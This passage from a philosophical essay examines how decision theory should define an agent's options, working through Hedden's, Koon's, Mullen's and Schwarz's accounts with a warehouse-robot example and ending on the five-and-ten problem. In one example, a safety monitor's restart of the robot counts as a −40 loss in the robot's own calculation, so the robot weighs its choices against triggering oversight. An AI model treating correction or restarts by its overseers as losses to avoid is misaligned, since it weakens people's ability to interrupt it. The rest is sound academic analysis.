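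His own restriction has trouble with a related case. *What are our options? (again)* rephrases it as a demand for "full control", meaning that the agent must be able to make true, and to make false, every non-trivial thing that an option entails. The post's example is the proposition that Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch. He can make this true by pressing. The proposition leaves open what the button does, because it would also be true if the button were an alarm and he left it alone. If Bob thinks he is equally likely to press or not, whatever the button does, his credence is 0.35 that he presses a light switch and 0.15 that he leaves an alarm alone. The proposition is then worth (0.35 × 10 + 0.15 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 7. That is more than either pressing or not pressing is worth, so admitting it as an option would again lead to bad advice. According to the post, full control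 is too weak a condition because it seems to allow this option.

If the condition is applied strictly, though, it excludes the ordinary options as well as that one. "Bob presses if and only if the button is a light switch" entails that he doesn't press an alarm button, and since there is no alarm button, he can't make that false. But "Bob presses" entails "Bob presses or the button is a light switch", and he can't make that false either. "Bob doesn't press" has the same problem. The original restriction on uncertain facts excludes all three propositions for the same reason, as long as Bob hasn't already ruled out the possibilities involved. Limiting the restriction to facts about the button alone would allow pressing and not pressing, but also the unwanted option. Schwarz can't easily accept that limit, since he relies on propositions that mix acts and facts to handle other cases. In one,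 someone who doesn't know that their shoelaces are undone could tie them but raises a hand instead.

A third condition does better on these examples: something is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by choosing it. Deciding to press the button might make Bob certain that he will press it, but not that he will turn on the light, or that he will press the button only if it is a light switch. Deciding which command to send can't make the two-armed robot certain that it will raise the crate. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz finds this condition better supported than certainty about one's abilities, because standard models of rational choice imply that an agent becomes certain of the option it chooses. He also questions why an agent would need to be certain of its options, since the expected-utility rule also uses the agent's beliefs and desires, and a rational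 agent can be unsure what those are.

An agent made of physical parts can rarely be certain that it can do something. A robot sends a lift command through a circuit, which can fail. If its credence that the circuit works is 0.999, it isn't certain that it can send the command, and choosing to send it won't make it certain. Schwarz's restriction doesn't help, because whether the circuit works is also uncertain and outside the robot's control. The option could be narrowed further, to deciding to send the command, but that depends on the robot's memory and processor, which can fail too. Requiring only confident belief instead of certainty brings back the original problem. If a failed circuit would cause a loss of 100,000, attempting to send the command would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100,000, or about −90, but a table that treated the robot as able to send the command would give it a value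 of 10.

According to Koon, Hedden later gave up the requirement that agents believe they can carry out their options, because he found no way for decision theory to accommodate uncertainty about whether they can. Suppose someone believes, correctly but without certainty, that they can walk a tightrope across a canyon. Walking it meets the requirement, so the theory might criticise them for staying off the rope, even though the risk makes staying off sensible.

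### Options that never occur to the agent

An agent can also lack any opinion about an act because it has never considered the act. Chappell, in *Option Ranges*, distinguishes between the alternatives an agent has, those it believes it has, and those it considers. The robot might be able to tilt crates with its arm without believing that it can. Or it might have that belief stored in memory but never retrieve it when a crate arrives.

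Chappell argues that the first list is always indefinitely long. Even a paralysed man who can move only one finger, and only slightly, has more options than moving it or keeping it still. He could spend a month tapping out a translation of the *Iliad* in Morse code. Any act can be done in countless ways, and some of the differences matter, as when someone salutes a flag sarcastically. Chappell uses this argument against act consequentialism, the moral theory that the right act is the available one with the best consequences. He argues that if nobody can survey all the available acts, nobody can know that any one of them is the best.

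The philosopher John Skorupski objected that when a building is about to explode, anyone can see that the best option is to leave. Chappell replies that we know leaving is right, but not that it is best, since the exits might be booby-trapped. That reply is weak against the expected-utility rule, which already weights such dangers by their probability. A long list of options isn't always a problem either. If the agent doesn't care how it leaves, it can treat a million ways of leaving as one option. But the expected-utility rule requires the best of all the options, and the agent can't rule out that one it has overlooked would be better than all those it has compared.

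Shortening the list of options isn't always a failure. Chappell quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams on a man who, discussing how to deal with business rivals, says that of course they could have the rivals killed, but should rule this out from the start. A better person wouldn't have thought of it. Chappell accepts that agents of good character may not notice some of the acts available to them.

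*Practical Imagination and its Limits* distinguishes between courses of action that are physically open to an agent and those that the agent does, or psychologically can, deliberate about. Philosophers disagree about which of these sets contains the agent's options. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference paper, defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for itself. Someone choosing where to take their partner to dinner, for example, doesn't choose among all the restaurants in town, since they may not know them all. The paper argues that an agent can't get all its options by filtering a list of what already exists, because some are products of imagination, as when a painter deciding what to paint invents something new.

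The paper notes that philosophers have written mostly about how people should choose and little about how they generate options. On its account, a person can lack an option in two ways. They might have no information that would let them imagine becoming a doctor, or they might imagine it clearly but dismiss it because they don't see themselves as someone who could do it. More information would help the first person but not necessarily the second. Every option set is also finite on this account, because a limited mind can form only finitely many representations. But people can be wrong about what is feasible for them, so the account implies that Jane's twin would have the option of fording a creek that she can't ford.

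Whether an overlooked act is an option depends partly on what the list of options is for. A list used to predict what the robot will do should leave out tilting if the robot's program has no representation of it, but engineers who want to know how much better the robot could perform should include it. It is harder to decide what to include when the list is used for advice or criticism. Koon observes that it seems unfair to blame someone for missing a best option that they had no inkling of, but makes an exception for people who are ignorant through their own negligence. Schwarz's definition of ability doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on which variations in an agent's beliefs are possible. Under this definition, the robot can tilt the crate if those variations include learning that arms can tilt crates, but not if they include only changes in its credences about things it already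 represents.

A limited agent can still allow for acts it hasn't thought of. The robot can decide whether to search for better acts the way it would decide whether to find out if its arm can tilt crates, by weighing the possible gain against the effort. It doesn't need to know what it might find, but it needs credences about how good the undiscovered acts are, which are hard to form. Chappell raises this difficulty against the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed looking for good solutions with an acceptable amount of computation. A very good option would justify a very long search, but there is no general way to tell beforehand whether such an option exists.

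## Whether options are decisions or outward acts

An agent can rarely be certain that its body will do what it has decided to do, so perhaps its only options are decisions. Hedden proposes that an agent's options at any moment are the decisions it can make then, and that bodily acts are never options. On this view, Jane's options at the creek are deciding to ford it and deciding to turn back.

Suppose getting across the creek is worth 10 to Jane, turning back 0 and drowning −100. Her credence is 0.7 that deciding to ford the creek would get her across and 0.3 that she would drown. "Jane fords the creek" has an expected utility of 10, because it can't be true if she drowns on the way. "Jane decides to ford the creek" can be true even if she drowns, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23. Deciding to turn back is better, provided she expects to carry out that decision.

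### Hedden's three requirements

Hedden reaches this view by asking what the word "ought" is for. Suppose someone has good reason to believe that some pills are painkillers, but they are rat poison, and a friend has a headache. In one sense this person ought not to give the friend the pills, but in another sense, which depends on the person's beliefs, they ought to. Hedden is interested in the second sense. He thinks this "ought" should guide agents, show when they deserve criticism, and predict what they will do if they are rational.

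He derives three requirements from these uses. The ability requirement is that an agent can take each of its options, since it is useless to advise someone to have cured cancer two weeks ago and unfair to criticise them for not having done so. The belief requirement is that the agent believes it can take each of them, so fording the creek isn't an option for Jane if she doubts she can do it. The mental-state requirement is that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Otherwise Jane and her double ought to do different things, though neither could tell which of them she was.

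The cases of Jane and her double showed that outward acts don't meet all three requirements, whether options are the acts an agent can perform, believes it can perform or knows it can perform. Hedden therefore looks for a kind of act that an agent can perform if and only if it believes it can.

Decisions seem to be of this kind because what people can decide seems to depend only on what they think and want. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, you can make any decision except one that you believe you wouldn't carry out. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this. In an hour, someone will offer you a drink that would make you temporarily ill. You can earn a large sum by deciding now to drink it, and you keep the money even if you later refuse. But you know that you will refuse when the time comes, so it seems you can't decide to drink it.

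If Bratman is right, agents with the same beliefs can make the same decisions, and an agent that knows its own beliefs also knows which decisions it can make. Hedden's view doesn't depend on Bratman's account. Some people may be unable to decide to commit a murder because the idea repels them too much, but that aversion, like a belief, is a mental state. Hedden defines an option set as a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "the agent decides now to do such-and-such, and nothing more", each of which the agent can make true.

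The definition also takes into account the bad effects of deciding itself. Hedden imagines a man who would rather stay home from church tomorrow but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church, though not people who forget or oversleep. If "I stay home" were an option, its expected utility would include the chance that he stays home because he overslept, and if that chance were high enough, staying home might have the highest expected utility. But given his beliefs, "I decide to stay home" is certain to bring punishment. Counting the effects of deciding suits an embedded agent, whose decisions are physical events with effects of their own. If the warehouse robot needs a longer computation to decide to lift than to wait, the extra heat counts against deciding to lift, even if the arm then jams.

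### Perspective and ability

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz derives a general form of the conflict behind these requirements from two principles that are each hard to give up. The first is that what an agent ought to do, judged from its own perspective, depends only on its evidence. The second is that agents ought to do only what they can. It would be absurd, for example, to insist that a lost hiker should use the map on his phone when the battery is dead. Together, the principles imply that an agent ought to do something only if its evidence establishes that it can. The evidence must also rule out better acts, since a chess player ought to move the bishop only if no better move is available. The conflict arises because people are often unsure what they can do.

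Schwarz adapts an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson about Jill, a physician treating a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill can't find out which. She ought to give drug A. Suppose someone has secretly thrown away drug A and put the lethal drug in its packaging. Jill's evidence is the same, but she can no longer give drug A. Schwarz would say that she ought to give the drug in drug A's packaging, which she can do in both versions.

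Even that act might not be available to Jill, because the package might be empty, or she might have a seizure before she can open it. We could then say that she ought to try to open it. If we keep revising the description in this way, we reach acts that are supposed to be available beyond doubt. Schwarz calls them "willings", and notes that other philosophers speak of tryings, intentions or decisions. He also explains why people still say that Jill ought to give drug A. In ordinary conversation we ignore remote possibilities such as swapped drugs, and the statement can be true until someone draws attention to them.

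This is a second argument for something like Hedden's view. But Schwarz doubts that any real event could be a willing, because for any physical event we can imagine an agent who isn't sure it can bring that event about. He concludes that willings are useful fictions.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, agrees that agents can be wrong about which decisions they can make. A smoker may be certain that they can decide to quit when their addiction prevents that decision. Others may be unable to decide on an act because they find it too repellent, or because something outside them would interfere. So treating options as decisions instead of outward acts doesn't by itself reconcile what agents can do with what they believe they can do.

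His own account starts from the requirement that an agent be certain it can take each of its options, because otherwise the expected-utility rule leaves out the risk of failure. For instance, if two levers each pay $100 when pulled but one might jam, the rule assigns the same value to pulling either, though anyone sensible would choose the reliable one.

He then shows why it doesn't help to require actual ability as well. Suppose there are three levers, and you can pull A or B but not C. You are certain, however, that you can pull B or C but not A. Pulling A or C would be wonderful and pulling B terrible. B is the only lever that you both can pull and are certain you can pull, so it would be your only option and you ought to pull it. That can't be right, since from your own perspective C is far better.

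Mullen therefore moves the ability requirement from options to what the agent ought to do. An agent ought to do as much as it can of its best option. If the best option is to pull a lever, but something would stop your arm, you ought to try. If you can't even decide to pull it, there is nothing you ought to do. Options could still be decisions or other acts on this view, but Mullen prefers decisions because they give more sensible results in particular cases. An agent's options are then typically the decisions it is certain it can make.

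For an agent that isn't certain it can make a decision, he adds a more unusual option. If Jane thought a demon might stop her from deciding to ford the creek, her option would be the conditional "if I were able to decide to ford the creek, I would decide to ford it". This lets her compare fording with her other options, but a conditional isn't an act. Mullen's account also makes the option set a poorer guide to what an agent will do, because the set can contain decisions the agent can't make but is certain it can.

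### Koon's argument from hidden blockers

Suppose a device hidden in Jane's hat monitors her brain and would stop her if she were about to decide to ford the creek. She is never tempted to ford it, so the device does nothing, and her beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without it. But she can't decide to ford the creek. So if options must be within an agent's ability, two agents with the same mental states can have different options, even if all options are decisions.

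Hedden considers a version of this case, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon replaces the device. Hedden replies that someone in this position can't properly exercise their rational capacities, so the demands of rationality don't apply to them. Everyone else still has options that depend only on their mental states.

Koon answers with the example of a man who can decide to invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would step in only if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He buys lottery tickets and loses his money. Hedden's reply implies that nobody can call this irrational, because an angel was watching, but the man clearly ought to have invested. The angel removes only one option, so the man is still responsible for choosing sensibly between the other two.

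According to Koon, Hedden later narrowed his reply to cases where the demon blocks what seems to the agent to be the best option. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp that would stop the man from investing. If the man jumped into the woodchipper instead of buying lottery tickets, he would still be acting irrationally. Koon admits that this approach makes it hard to criticise the man if he buys the tickets while wrongly believing that he could have invested. He seems to deserve criticism, but he has chosen the best option he really had.

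These cases count against the mental-state requirement, but they leave agents with some options. Koon also offers a stronger argument, which doesn't need a device or a demon:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be another agent in exactly the same mental state who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. This duplicate can't take any option, because even making a decision takes time.
3. An agent that can't take any option has no options. This follows from the ability requirement.
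4. If an agent has an option, every possible duplicate with the same mental state has it too. This is the mental-state requirement.
5. Therefore, no agent ever has any options.

The possibility of such a duplicate is hard to deny, since the argument requires only that someone in Jane's mental state could be about to be hit by lightning. Koon allows an exception to the conclusion for godlike beings that can act in an instant.

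Hedden might question whether decisions must take time. Koon notes that Hedden has elsewhere accepted that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide, so that humans fall short of the ideal. But the conclusion here is stronger, because if humans never have options, there is nothing they ought to do, and the "ought" that Hedden wants to explain can't be used to guide, criticise or predict anyone. Faster robots would have the same problem, since any computation in a physical machine takes time.

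A better reply might be that the duplicate can still decide, even though she won't live long enough to do so, in the sense that a pianist without a piano can still play. But that sense of "can" is too weak for ordinary options. It may seem more relevant to decisions because they don't need equipment, but a device that blocks a decision prevents it just as surely as a missing piano prevents a performance.

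Hedden could instead restrict the mental-state requirement to agents who survive long enough to decide something. This would be reasonable, because nobody needs advice for a moment they won't live through, and it would block the argument as Koon states it. But one can rebuild the argument with hidden devices. Suppose one duplicate's device blocks every decision except to ford the creek, while another's blocks every decision except to turn back. Each duplicate can decide something, but no decision is available to both. If Jane has only the options that all her duplicates have, she again has none. To avoid this, Hedden would have to exclude agents with only some of their decisions blocked, and the guardian angel case shows why that is implausible.

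His best remaining reply is to weaken the requirement so that agents with the same mental states have the same options under normal conditions. Advice and predictions based on decisions would then be right except when something unusual intervened. Koon replies that the same is true of simple bodily movements, so decisions no longer have a special claim to be the options. People may even know more about which movements they can make than about which decisions they can make. Mullen's smoker, for example, is wrong about whether they can decide to quit but can be quite sure that they can close a hand.

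### Options as bodily movements

Koon proposes that an option specifies what an agent will do over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty under its conscious control. The agent's limits determine how finely options are distinguished. If someone can't choose between moving a hand six micrometres and seven, the two count as the same movement. A new option set becomes available as soon as the agent can change any part of what it is doing.

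This account handles Jane's case as well as Hedden's does. Fording the creek isn't one of her options, because it isn't a single movement. Stepping into the water is an option, and its expected utility takes into account the risk that she will drown. But the account produces an enormous number of options. An agent with only 20 muscles, each of which it could tense or relax, would have 2²⁰ combinations to choose from, or more than a million. Koon accepts this, and points out that there are at least as many decisions, since an agent could decide on any of these combinations.

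The account is weaker when a movement might fail. In a variant of Pollock's example, your paralysed finger has probably recovered, and you will get $100 if you wiggle it but owe $10,000 if you try and fail. If your credence that it has recovered is 0.95, trying is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405 dollars. But if the finger has in fact recovered, the account counts "I wiggle my right finger" as one of your options, worth $100. Koon is willing to require that you believe you can make the movement, or that your evidence supports believing it, but both conditions are met here. Hedden's account avoids this particular mistake, because you can decide to wiggle the finger and then fail.

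### How far inward the robot's options can go

The warehouse robot's options can also be defined as internal steps that come before raising the crate, such as sending the lift command or finishing its comparison of lifting with waiting. If finishing the comparison is the option, the calculation can include every later failure in the memory, the circuit and the motor. But the power might fail before the comparison finishes. Starting the comparison also depends on the power, and a robot that has only started comparing hasn't chosen anything yet. Schwarz describes the same regress for an agent that suspects a demon would block its choice, since the demon might also block its attempt to choose.

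This defeats Hedden's claim that decisions meet all three requirements, but it doesn't show that decisions are a bad choice for the rows of a decision table. Many failures don't change how the options rank. In the original crate example, lifting is worth 4 and waiting 0. If there is a 1% chance of a power failure, worth −50 whatever the robot is about to decide, then lifting is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.5 = 3.46 and waiting −0.5, so lifting is still better. Mullen therefore lets agents ignore circumstances that would prevent them from taking any of their options, such as a sudden heart attack.

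Failures that affect only one option are a more serious problem. Suppose a safety monitor might restart the robot whenever its comparison is about to come out in favour of lifting, and a restart is worth −40. If the robot's credence that such a monitor is installed is $r$, continuing towards a decision to lift is worth

$$4(1-r)-40r=4-44r$$

This is less than 0, the value of deciding to wait, when $r$ is above 1/11. When $r$ is 0.2, it is −4.8. But "the robot decides to lift" still has a value of 4, because that proposition can't be true if the monitor interrupts the decision. The table is wrong about deciding in the same way it would be wrong about Jane if fording the creek were one of her options.

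One solution is to treat ability as a matter of degree and include the chance of failure in the calculation, as Pollock's formula does. This would let the robot deal with the monitor, but it would also remove much of the reason for replacing outward acts with internal steps such as decisions. A table could include "raise the crate", with its chance of failure and how bad failure would be, just as easily as "decide to lift". The designers could then use outward acts where failure would do little harm or is equally likely whatever the robot chooses, and commands or computations where a particular failure could change the ranking of options. They might list "raise the crate" for a robot with a reliable motor, but "send the lift command" if a seized motor could start a fire.

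On this view, Hedden and Koon disagree partly about how much detail a particular decision needs. The mental-state requirement also still partly holds, because two robots with the same program and memory contents would use the same table and reach the same result, even if one had a broken wire.

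## Schwarz's argument that no ordinary proposition can describe an option

Schwarz agrees that everyday decision tables can list either outward acts or decisions, depending on the case, but in *Objects of Choice* he looks for the kind of description that an exact theory would always use. He concludes that no ordinary proposition can describe an option. An ordinary proposition is one about how the world might be, including the agent's own body and mind.

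### What the description has to do

An act has many features the agent may not know about. Someone who eats a berry from a bush may be eating a blueberry on a Sunday without being sure of either fact. Schwarz counts this as a single act and treats an option as a partial description of it. He then sets conditions on these descriptions.

Schwarz's Ability condition requires that some decision available to the agent would make the option true. Cover, the converse, requires that for anything the agent can make true, there is an option whose choice would bring it about. A decision table for a hiker at a fork therefore needs a row for turning left and a row for turning right. Maximality requires that no option entails another, so "I raise a hand" can't appear alongside "I raise my left hand". Most importantly, an option must contain no information that the agent is unsure of. Schwarz claims that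 these conditions are plausible and fit together well, but he doesn't claim to have proved them.

A description can also contain too little. Suppose someone will get a reward for closing their eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them on purpose. They can't arrange to close them unintentionally, so they sensibly decide to keep them open. If their eyes close anyway, it will probably be by accident, so "I close my eyes" has a high expected utility. If that proposition were an option, the expected-utility rule would wrongly favour it.

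### Two movements of one hand

Suppose a patient wakes from surgery with her right hand under a blanket. The hand works, and she can turn it left or right. Her credence is 0.9 that it works and 0.1 that the operation has paralysed it. Paralysis would be worth −100 to her whatever she chose. If the hand works, turning it left would hurt a little and turning it right would hurt slightly more. A nurse is about to tell her whether it works, so she has nothing to gain by testing it.

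| Her choice | Hand works (0.9) | Hand paralysed (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −100 | −10.9 |
| Right | −2 | −100 | −11.8 |
| Still | 0 | −100 | −10 |

She should keep still, but it is hard to say which propositions belong in the first column. "I turn my hand left" can be true only if the hand works, so its expected utility is −1, and that of "I turn my hand right" is −2. "My hand stays still" is worth at most −10, because it leaves open that the hand is paralysed. With these propositions as rows, the rule would favour turning the hand left, even though moving it could not undo the paralysis. Schwarz similarly points out that his wish not to be paralysed gives him no reason to raise his arms.

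She could use the weaker propositions "either my hand is paralysed or I turn it left" and "either my hand is paralysed or I turn it right", which don't presuppose that her hand works. But both are true if it is paralysed, so they don't exclude each other, and the table no longer has a separate row for each movement. Any description that always distinguishes the movements includes a fact she doubts.

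In an example Schwarz borrows from Jeffrey, the problem arises for many options at once. An experienced marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and so selects among thousands of combinations of force in his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each combination, but he couldn't describe any of them. One might object that he chooses only to aim at the target, and that some automatic process does the rest. Schwarz replies that the direction in which he points the rifle is also a voluntary choice, because he has reasons for it, given his goals and what he knows about the wind.

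### Decisions, intentions and attempts

"I decide to turn my hand left" looks like a better row for the patient's table. It can be true even if her hand is paralysed, and it excludes "I decide to turn my hand right". Schwarz thinks it is an improvement but doesn't meet his conditions.

People usually describe a decision or an intention by its content, as when they say that the marksman decides to shoot at the target. This description isn't specific enough, because it would be equally true if he had held the rifle slightly differently. "He decides to set his joints in configuration V" is specific enough, but he has no idea which configuration V is. Suppose someone offers him a prize for deciding on exactly V. If that decision were one of his options under that description, he would be irrational not to win the prize, which is absurd.

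Decisions don't provide certainty either. Schwarz asks why the patient, if she decides to turn her hand left, should be absolutely certain that this is what she decided, or that she really made a decision. She may also be unable to make that decision and not know it, as Koon's example of the hidden device showed.

He raises the same objections to attempts, but Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, defend a view of trying that makes attempts more promising as options. They argue that trying is "agentially perfect", meaning that a person tries to do something if and only if they try to try to do it. They suggest that this could support a new argument that attempts are the options in decision theory. They also argue that people can try to do what they are certain they can't. Someone might push a brick wall as hard as possible to prove that nobody can topple it, or try to lift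 a rock by staring at it. If they are right, Pollock was too quick to conclude that nobody can try to paint a block that has already burned.

Agential perfection rules out cases in which an agent tries to try but fails to try. It doesn't rule out a device that would prevent the agent from doing either. It also doesn't help with the marksman, because his attempt to hit the target fits the same description whichever configuration he uses.

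Another response is to drop the demand that agents have such secure access to their options. Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein do this in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2023), which PhilArchive lists as citing Schwarz's article. They argue that people are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own credences, utilities and available acts, and that decision theory may therefore give guidance based on facts the agent can't access. They challenge the condition that creates the conflict but don't directly address Schwarz's own solution.

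Jeffrey had proposed that an option might not be a proposition at all, but an assignment of probabilities to several propositions. The patient would choose a gamble: a 0.9 chance of turning her hand left and a 0.1 chance of no movement. She wouldn't need to be certain of either. Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this, but he wants to know where the probabilities come from. He imagines a robot whose signal for moving left always succeeds on a clear, dry floor, succeeds half the time on a slippery one, and fails if there is a wall in the way. Its chance of moving left is then

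$$Cr(\text{no wall, dry})+0.5\,Cr(\text{no wall, slippery})$$

where $Cr$ is the robot's credence. With credences of 0.7 and 0.2, this comes to 0.8. If the robot learns that someone has probably spilled water, the credences might change to 0.1 and 0.8, and the chance falls to 0.5. Designers could program this formula into the robot, but it would be wrong as soon as someone fitted better wheels. The robot needs to learn how its signals affect its movements, and for that it needs some way to represent the choice of a signal separately from the movement that follows.

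### Options as labels

Schwarz's solution is to add new elements to the things the agent assigns probabilities to. He assumes that whenever an agent chooses, its beliefs and desires produce an internal control state, which causes a movement, a shift of attention or a new plan. Each control state $X$ has its own element $X^*$, which he calls a "virtual" option proposition. The agent deliberates about $X^*$, and if it chooses $X^*$, it becomes certain of it and its make-up causes $X$.

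$X^*$ is a label whose only link to the control state is causal. It doesn't mean "I turn my hand left", "I decide to turn my hand left" or "such-and-such neurons fire". Such labels avoid the conflict because they exclude one another by stipulation, and so can distinguish thousands of configurations, but entail nothing about the world. Becoming certain of a label therefore doesn't require certainty about any ordinary fact.

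The agent now assigns probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be and a label. In the patient's case there are four relevant ways the world might be: her hand turns left, it turns right, it works but stays still, or it is paralysed. With three labels, that makes 12 pairs. All of them are logically possible, even the one in which she chooses the label that usually goes with "left" and her hand turns right. But she has learned from experience to give that pair a very low probability.

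These probabilities connect the labels to outcomes. If $P$ is the agent's extended probability function, $O$ ranges over the possible outcomes and $U$ is their utility, then

$$EU(X^*)=\sum_O U(O)\,P(O\mid X^*)$$

Causal decision theorists would replace the conditional probability with the probability of $O$ on the supposition that the agent chooses $X^*$. The label has no value of its own. If choosing $X^*$ gives the patient a 0.9 chance of turning her hand left and leaves a 0.1 chance that it is paralysed, then $X^*$ is worth −0.9 − 10 = −10.9, as in the table. The label for keeping still is worth −10, so she keeps still.

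Schwarz suggests reserving "credence" for probabilities of ordinary propositions, because only these concern how the world might be. Within the agent's credences, choosing $X^*$ looks like one of Jeffrey's gambles. The extended probabilities explain why this gamble is available and how it changes as the agent learns.

The labels could also help identify which of the functions from states to outcomes in Savage's theory the agent can perform. If the warehouse robot is sure what each label would lead to in each state, each label determines one function. Three labels, for lifting, waiting and tilting, would pick out the three functions the robot can perform from the 25 it has to rank. Schwarz acknowledges that the states and outcomes would still have to be specified.

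### The same device for perception

The proposal mirrors an account of perception that Schwarz developed earlier in *Imaginary Foundations* (2018). In the standard Bayesian model of learning, an agent becomes certain of a piece of evidence and then sets its other credences to their earlier values conditional on that evidence. But someone who glimpses a tablecloth in poor light doesn't become certain that it is green, and may not even be certain how it looks to them. Jeffrey suggested that the glimpse might simply change their credences to, say, 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue. As with his gambles, he didn't explain how the experience and the person's earlier beliefs produce these numbers.

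A second glimpse of the cloth from the same spot should change the person's credences very little, whereas an equally unclear view from another angle might change them a lot. Their credences about the cloth's colour don't record which view they have already had.

Schwarz again imagines a robot. Each signal from its visual sensor makes it certain of a label $I$, which has no meaning beyond its probabilistic links to ordinary propositions. Suppose the robot initially thinks that the cloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue. It gives the label a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the signal arrives,

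$$P(\text{green}\mid I)=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14}{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac18}=\frac12$$

and red and blue fall to 1/4 each. The robot now strongly expects the same label if it looks again from the same place, so a second look hardly affects its credences. If engineers installed sensors that produced different electrical signals, they would have to change which signal goes with which label, but perhaps nothing in the robot's database.

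In perception, a physical signal makes the robot certain of a label, and its beliefs about the world change as a result. In action, the robot's beliefs and desires select a label, and a physical signal follows. Schwarz speculates that the perceptual labels could make experience seem to reveal non-physical facts even in an entirely physical world, because no ordinary information would settle which label is true. In *Newly published*, a short blog post, Schwarz wonders why choices don't seem non-physical in the same way. A reader suggests that they do, and that this is the traditional problem of free will. Schwarz finds the idea intriguing but is unsure.

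### Whether the labels make the robot a dualistic agent

The labels look much like the symbols that AIXI sends to its environment. They form a fixed list, and the agent doesn't need evidence that they are available. Schwarz notes that artificial intelligence researchers commonly represent options in roughly this way. He may seem to have only moved the dualistic agent's controller inside the robot's casing, between the part that chooses and the rest of the machine.

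Unlike AIXI, a robot with labels can still have ordinary beliefs about its own processor, arm and power switch. It can learn that choosing the label for lifting while standing in a certain spot will probably cut its power, and the label's expected utility will then include that result.

Two links connect a label to a movement. The first, from the label to the control state, is physically built into the agent. In Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency*, designers build a robot so that choosing one label activates a red wire and choosing another activates a blue one. Schwarz suspects that evolution has done something similar for humans. The robot learns the second link, from the control state to the movement, by trial and error, for instance by choosing labels at random early in its life and watching what happens.

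The label is harmless if a technician swaps the warehouse robot's wires for lifting and reversing. The robot will make some mistakes, but it will then learn that the label it used for reversing now raises the arm, without needing to know about the wires. The design can also tolerate faults in the built-in link, such as a low battery that sometimes stops a command from reaching the wire, because the robot can learn how often a label has no effect.

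It is less harmless when something interferes with the choice itself. The safety monitor might restart the robot before it decides to lift, and the label's expected utility, like the decision's, leaves out how bad a restart would be. Schwarz recognises this problem in a case where an agent merely suspects that a demon would strike it down for deciding to turn left. He is inclined to limit decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, and admits that this may exclude even cases of mere suspicion. That is a substantial restriction for an embedded agent, because its choosing is a physical process that other parts of the world can interrupt. The robot also can't consider warming its casing by planning for longer unless one of its labels stands for continuing to plan.

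In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz goes further and suggests that the agent's database should perhaps contain nothing about what causes its choices. The warehouse robot that almost never lifts flimsy crates would then no longer treat choosing to lift as evidence that the crate is sturdy, so lifting would be worth 4 to it instead of 8.5. Ignoring the causes stops the robot from choosing an act merely because the act would be good news about the past. But the robot would then treat its choices differently from other events, which conflicts with Herrmann's richness requirement. Schwarz calls the resulting picture of choice a fiction, but suspects that the only correct alternative would represent agents as physical systems, which would be much harder to work with.

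The labels don't determine which of the robot's physical states are control states. Schwarz defines a control state by its function, which is to guide behaviour in line with the agent's beliefs and desires. In the warehouse robot, both the memory cell that stores the command and the signal on the motor wire fit that description. Humans have a hierarchy of control systems, which Schwarz deliberately leaves out of his model. He says a complete model of an agent would have to specify its available control states. His proposal lets the robot represent its options without assuming facts it doubts, but whoever builds the model still has to decide where in the machine the choice takes place.

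## Options the agent already knows it will not take

Suppose the warehouse robot's builders have settled where in the machine the choice takes place, so the robot has a definite list of commands. It can still run into trouble if it predicts its own choice. It knows its own program and can read its own sensors, so it may be able to work out that it will wait. Lifting is then on its list even though the robot is certain it won't lift. It isn't clear what lifting is worth to such a robot, or whether it is still an option.

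In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of lifting depends on the robot's credence that the crate is sturdy given that it lifts. The usual definition of a conditional credence divides one credence by another. If the robot's credence that it will lift is 0, its credence that it will lift a sturdy crate must also be 0, so

$$P(\text{sturdy}\mid\text{lift})=\frac{P(\text{sturdy and lift})}{P(\text{lift})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

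Zero divided by zero is undefined, so the robot gets no answer about whether lifting is good or bad and can't confirm that waiting is better.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent can hardly avoid knowing which options it will not take. It has credence 1 in every logical truth, including truths about what a given program does with given inputs, so if it knows its own program and its inputs, it already knows what it will do. A real robot can't draw every logical conclusion at once, but it might still work out what it will do before it acts.

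One remedy is to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by division. The robot could then have a credence of 0.8 that the crate is sturdy given that the robot lifts it, even if the robot is certain that it won't. But the laws of probability would also permit a credence of 0.5, and lifting would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. A robot with that credence would wait, and because it never lifted anything, it would never learn that its credence was wrong.

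Savage's formula avoids the division because it uses only the robot's credence in each state. Lifting is worth 4 no matter how unlikely the robot thinks it is to lift. But the formula requires a table of what each act leads to in each state, and an embedded agent may have to work out that table from a description of a world that includes itself.

### The five-and-ten problem

A simple example shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant represent the agent and its universe as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe program outputs 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. With $A$ for what the agent takes and $U$ for what it gets, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

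$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10\rightarrow U=y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. If the search ends without one, it takes the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always finds a proof that favours the five and so takes the five, even though taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10.

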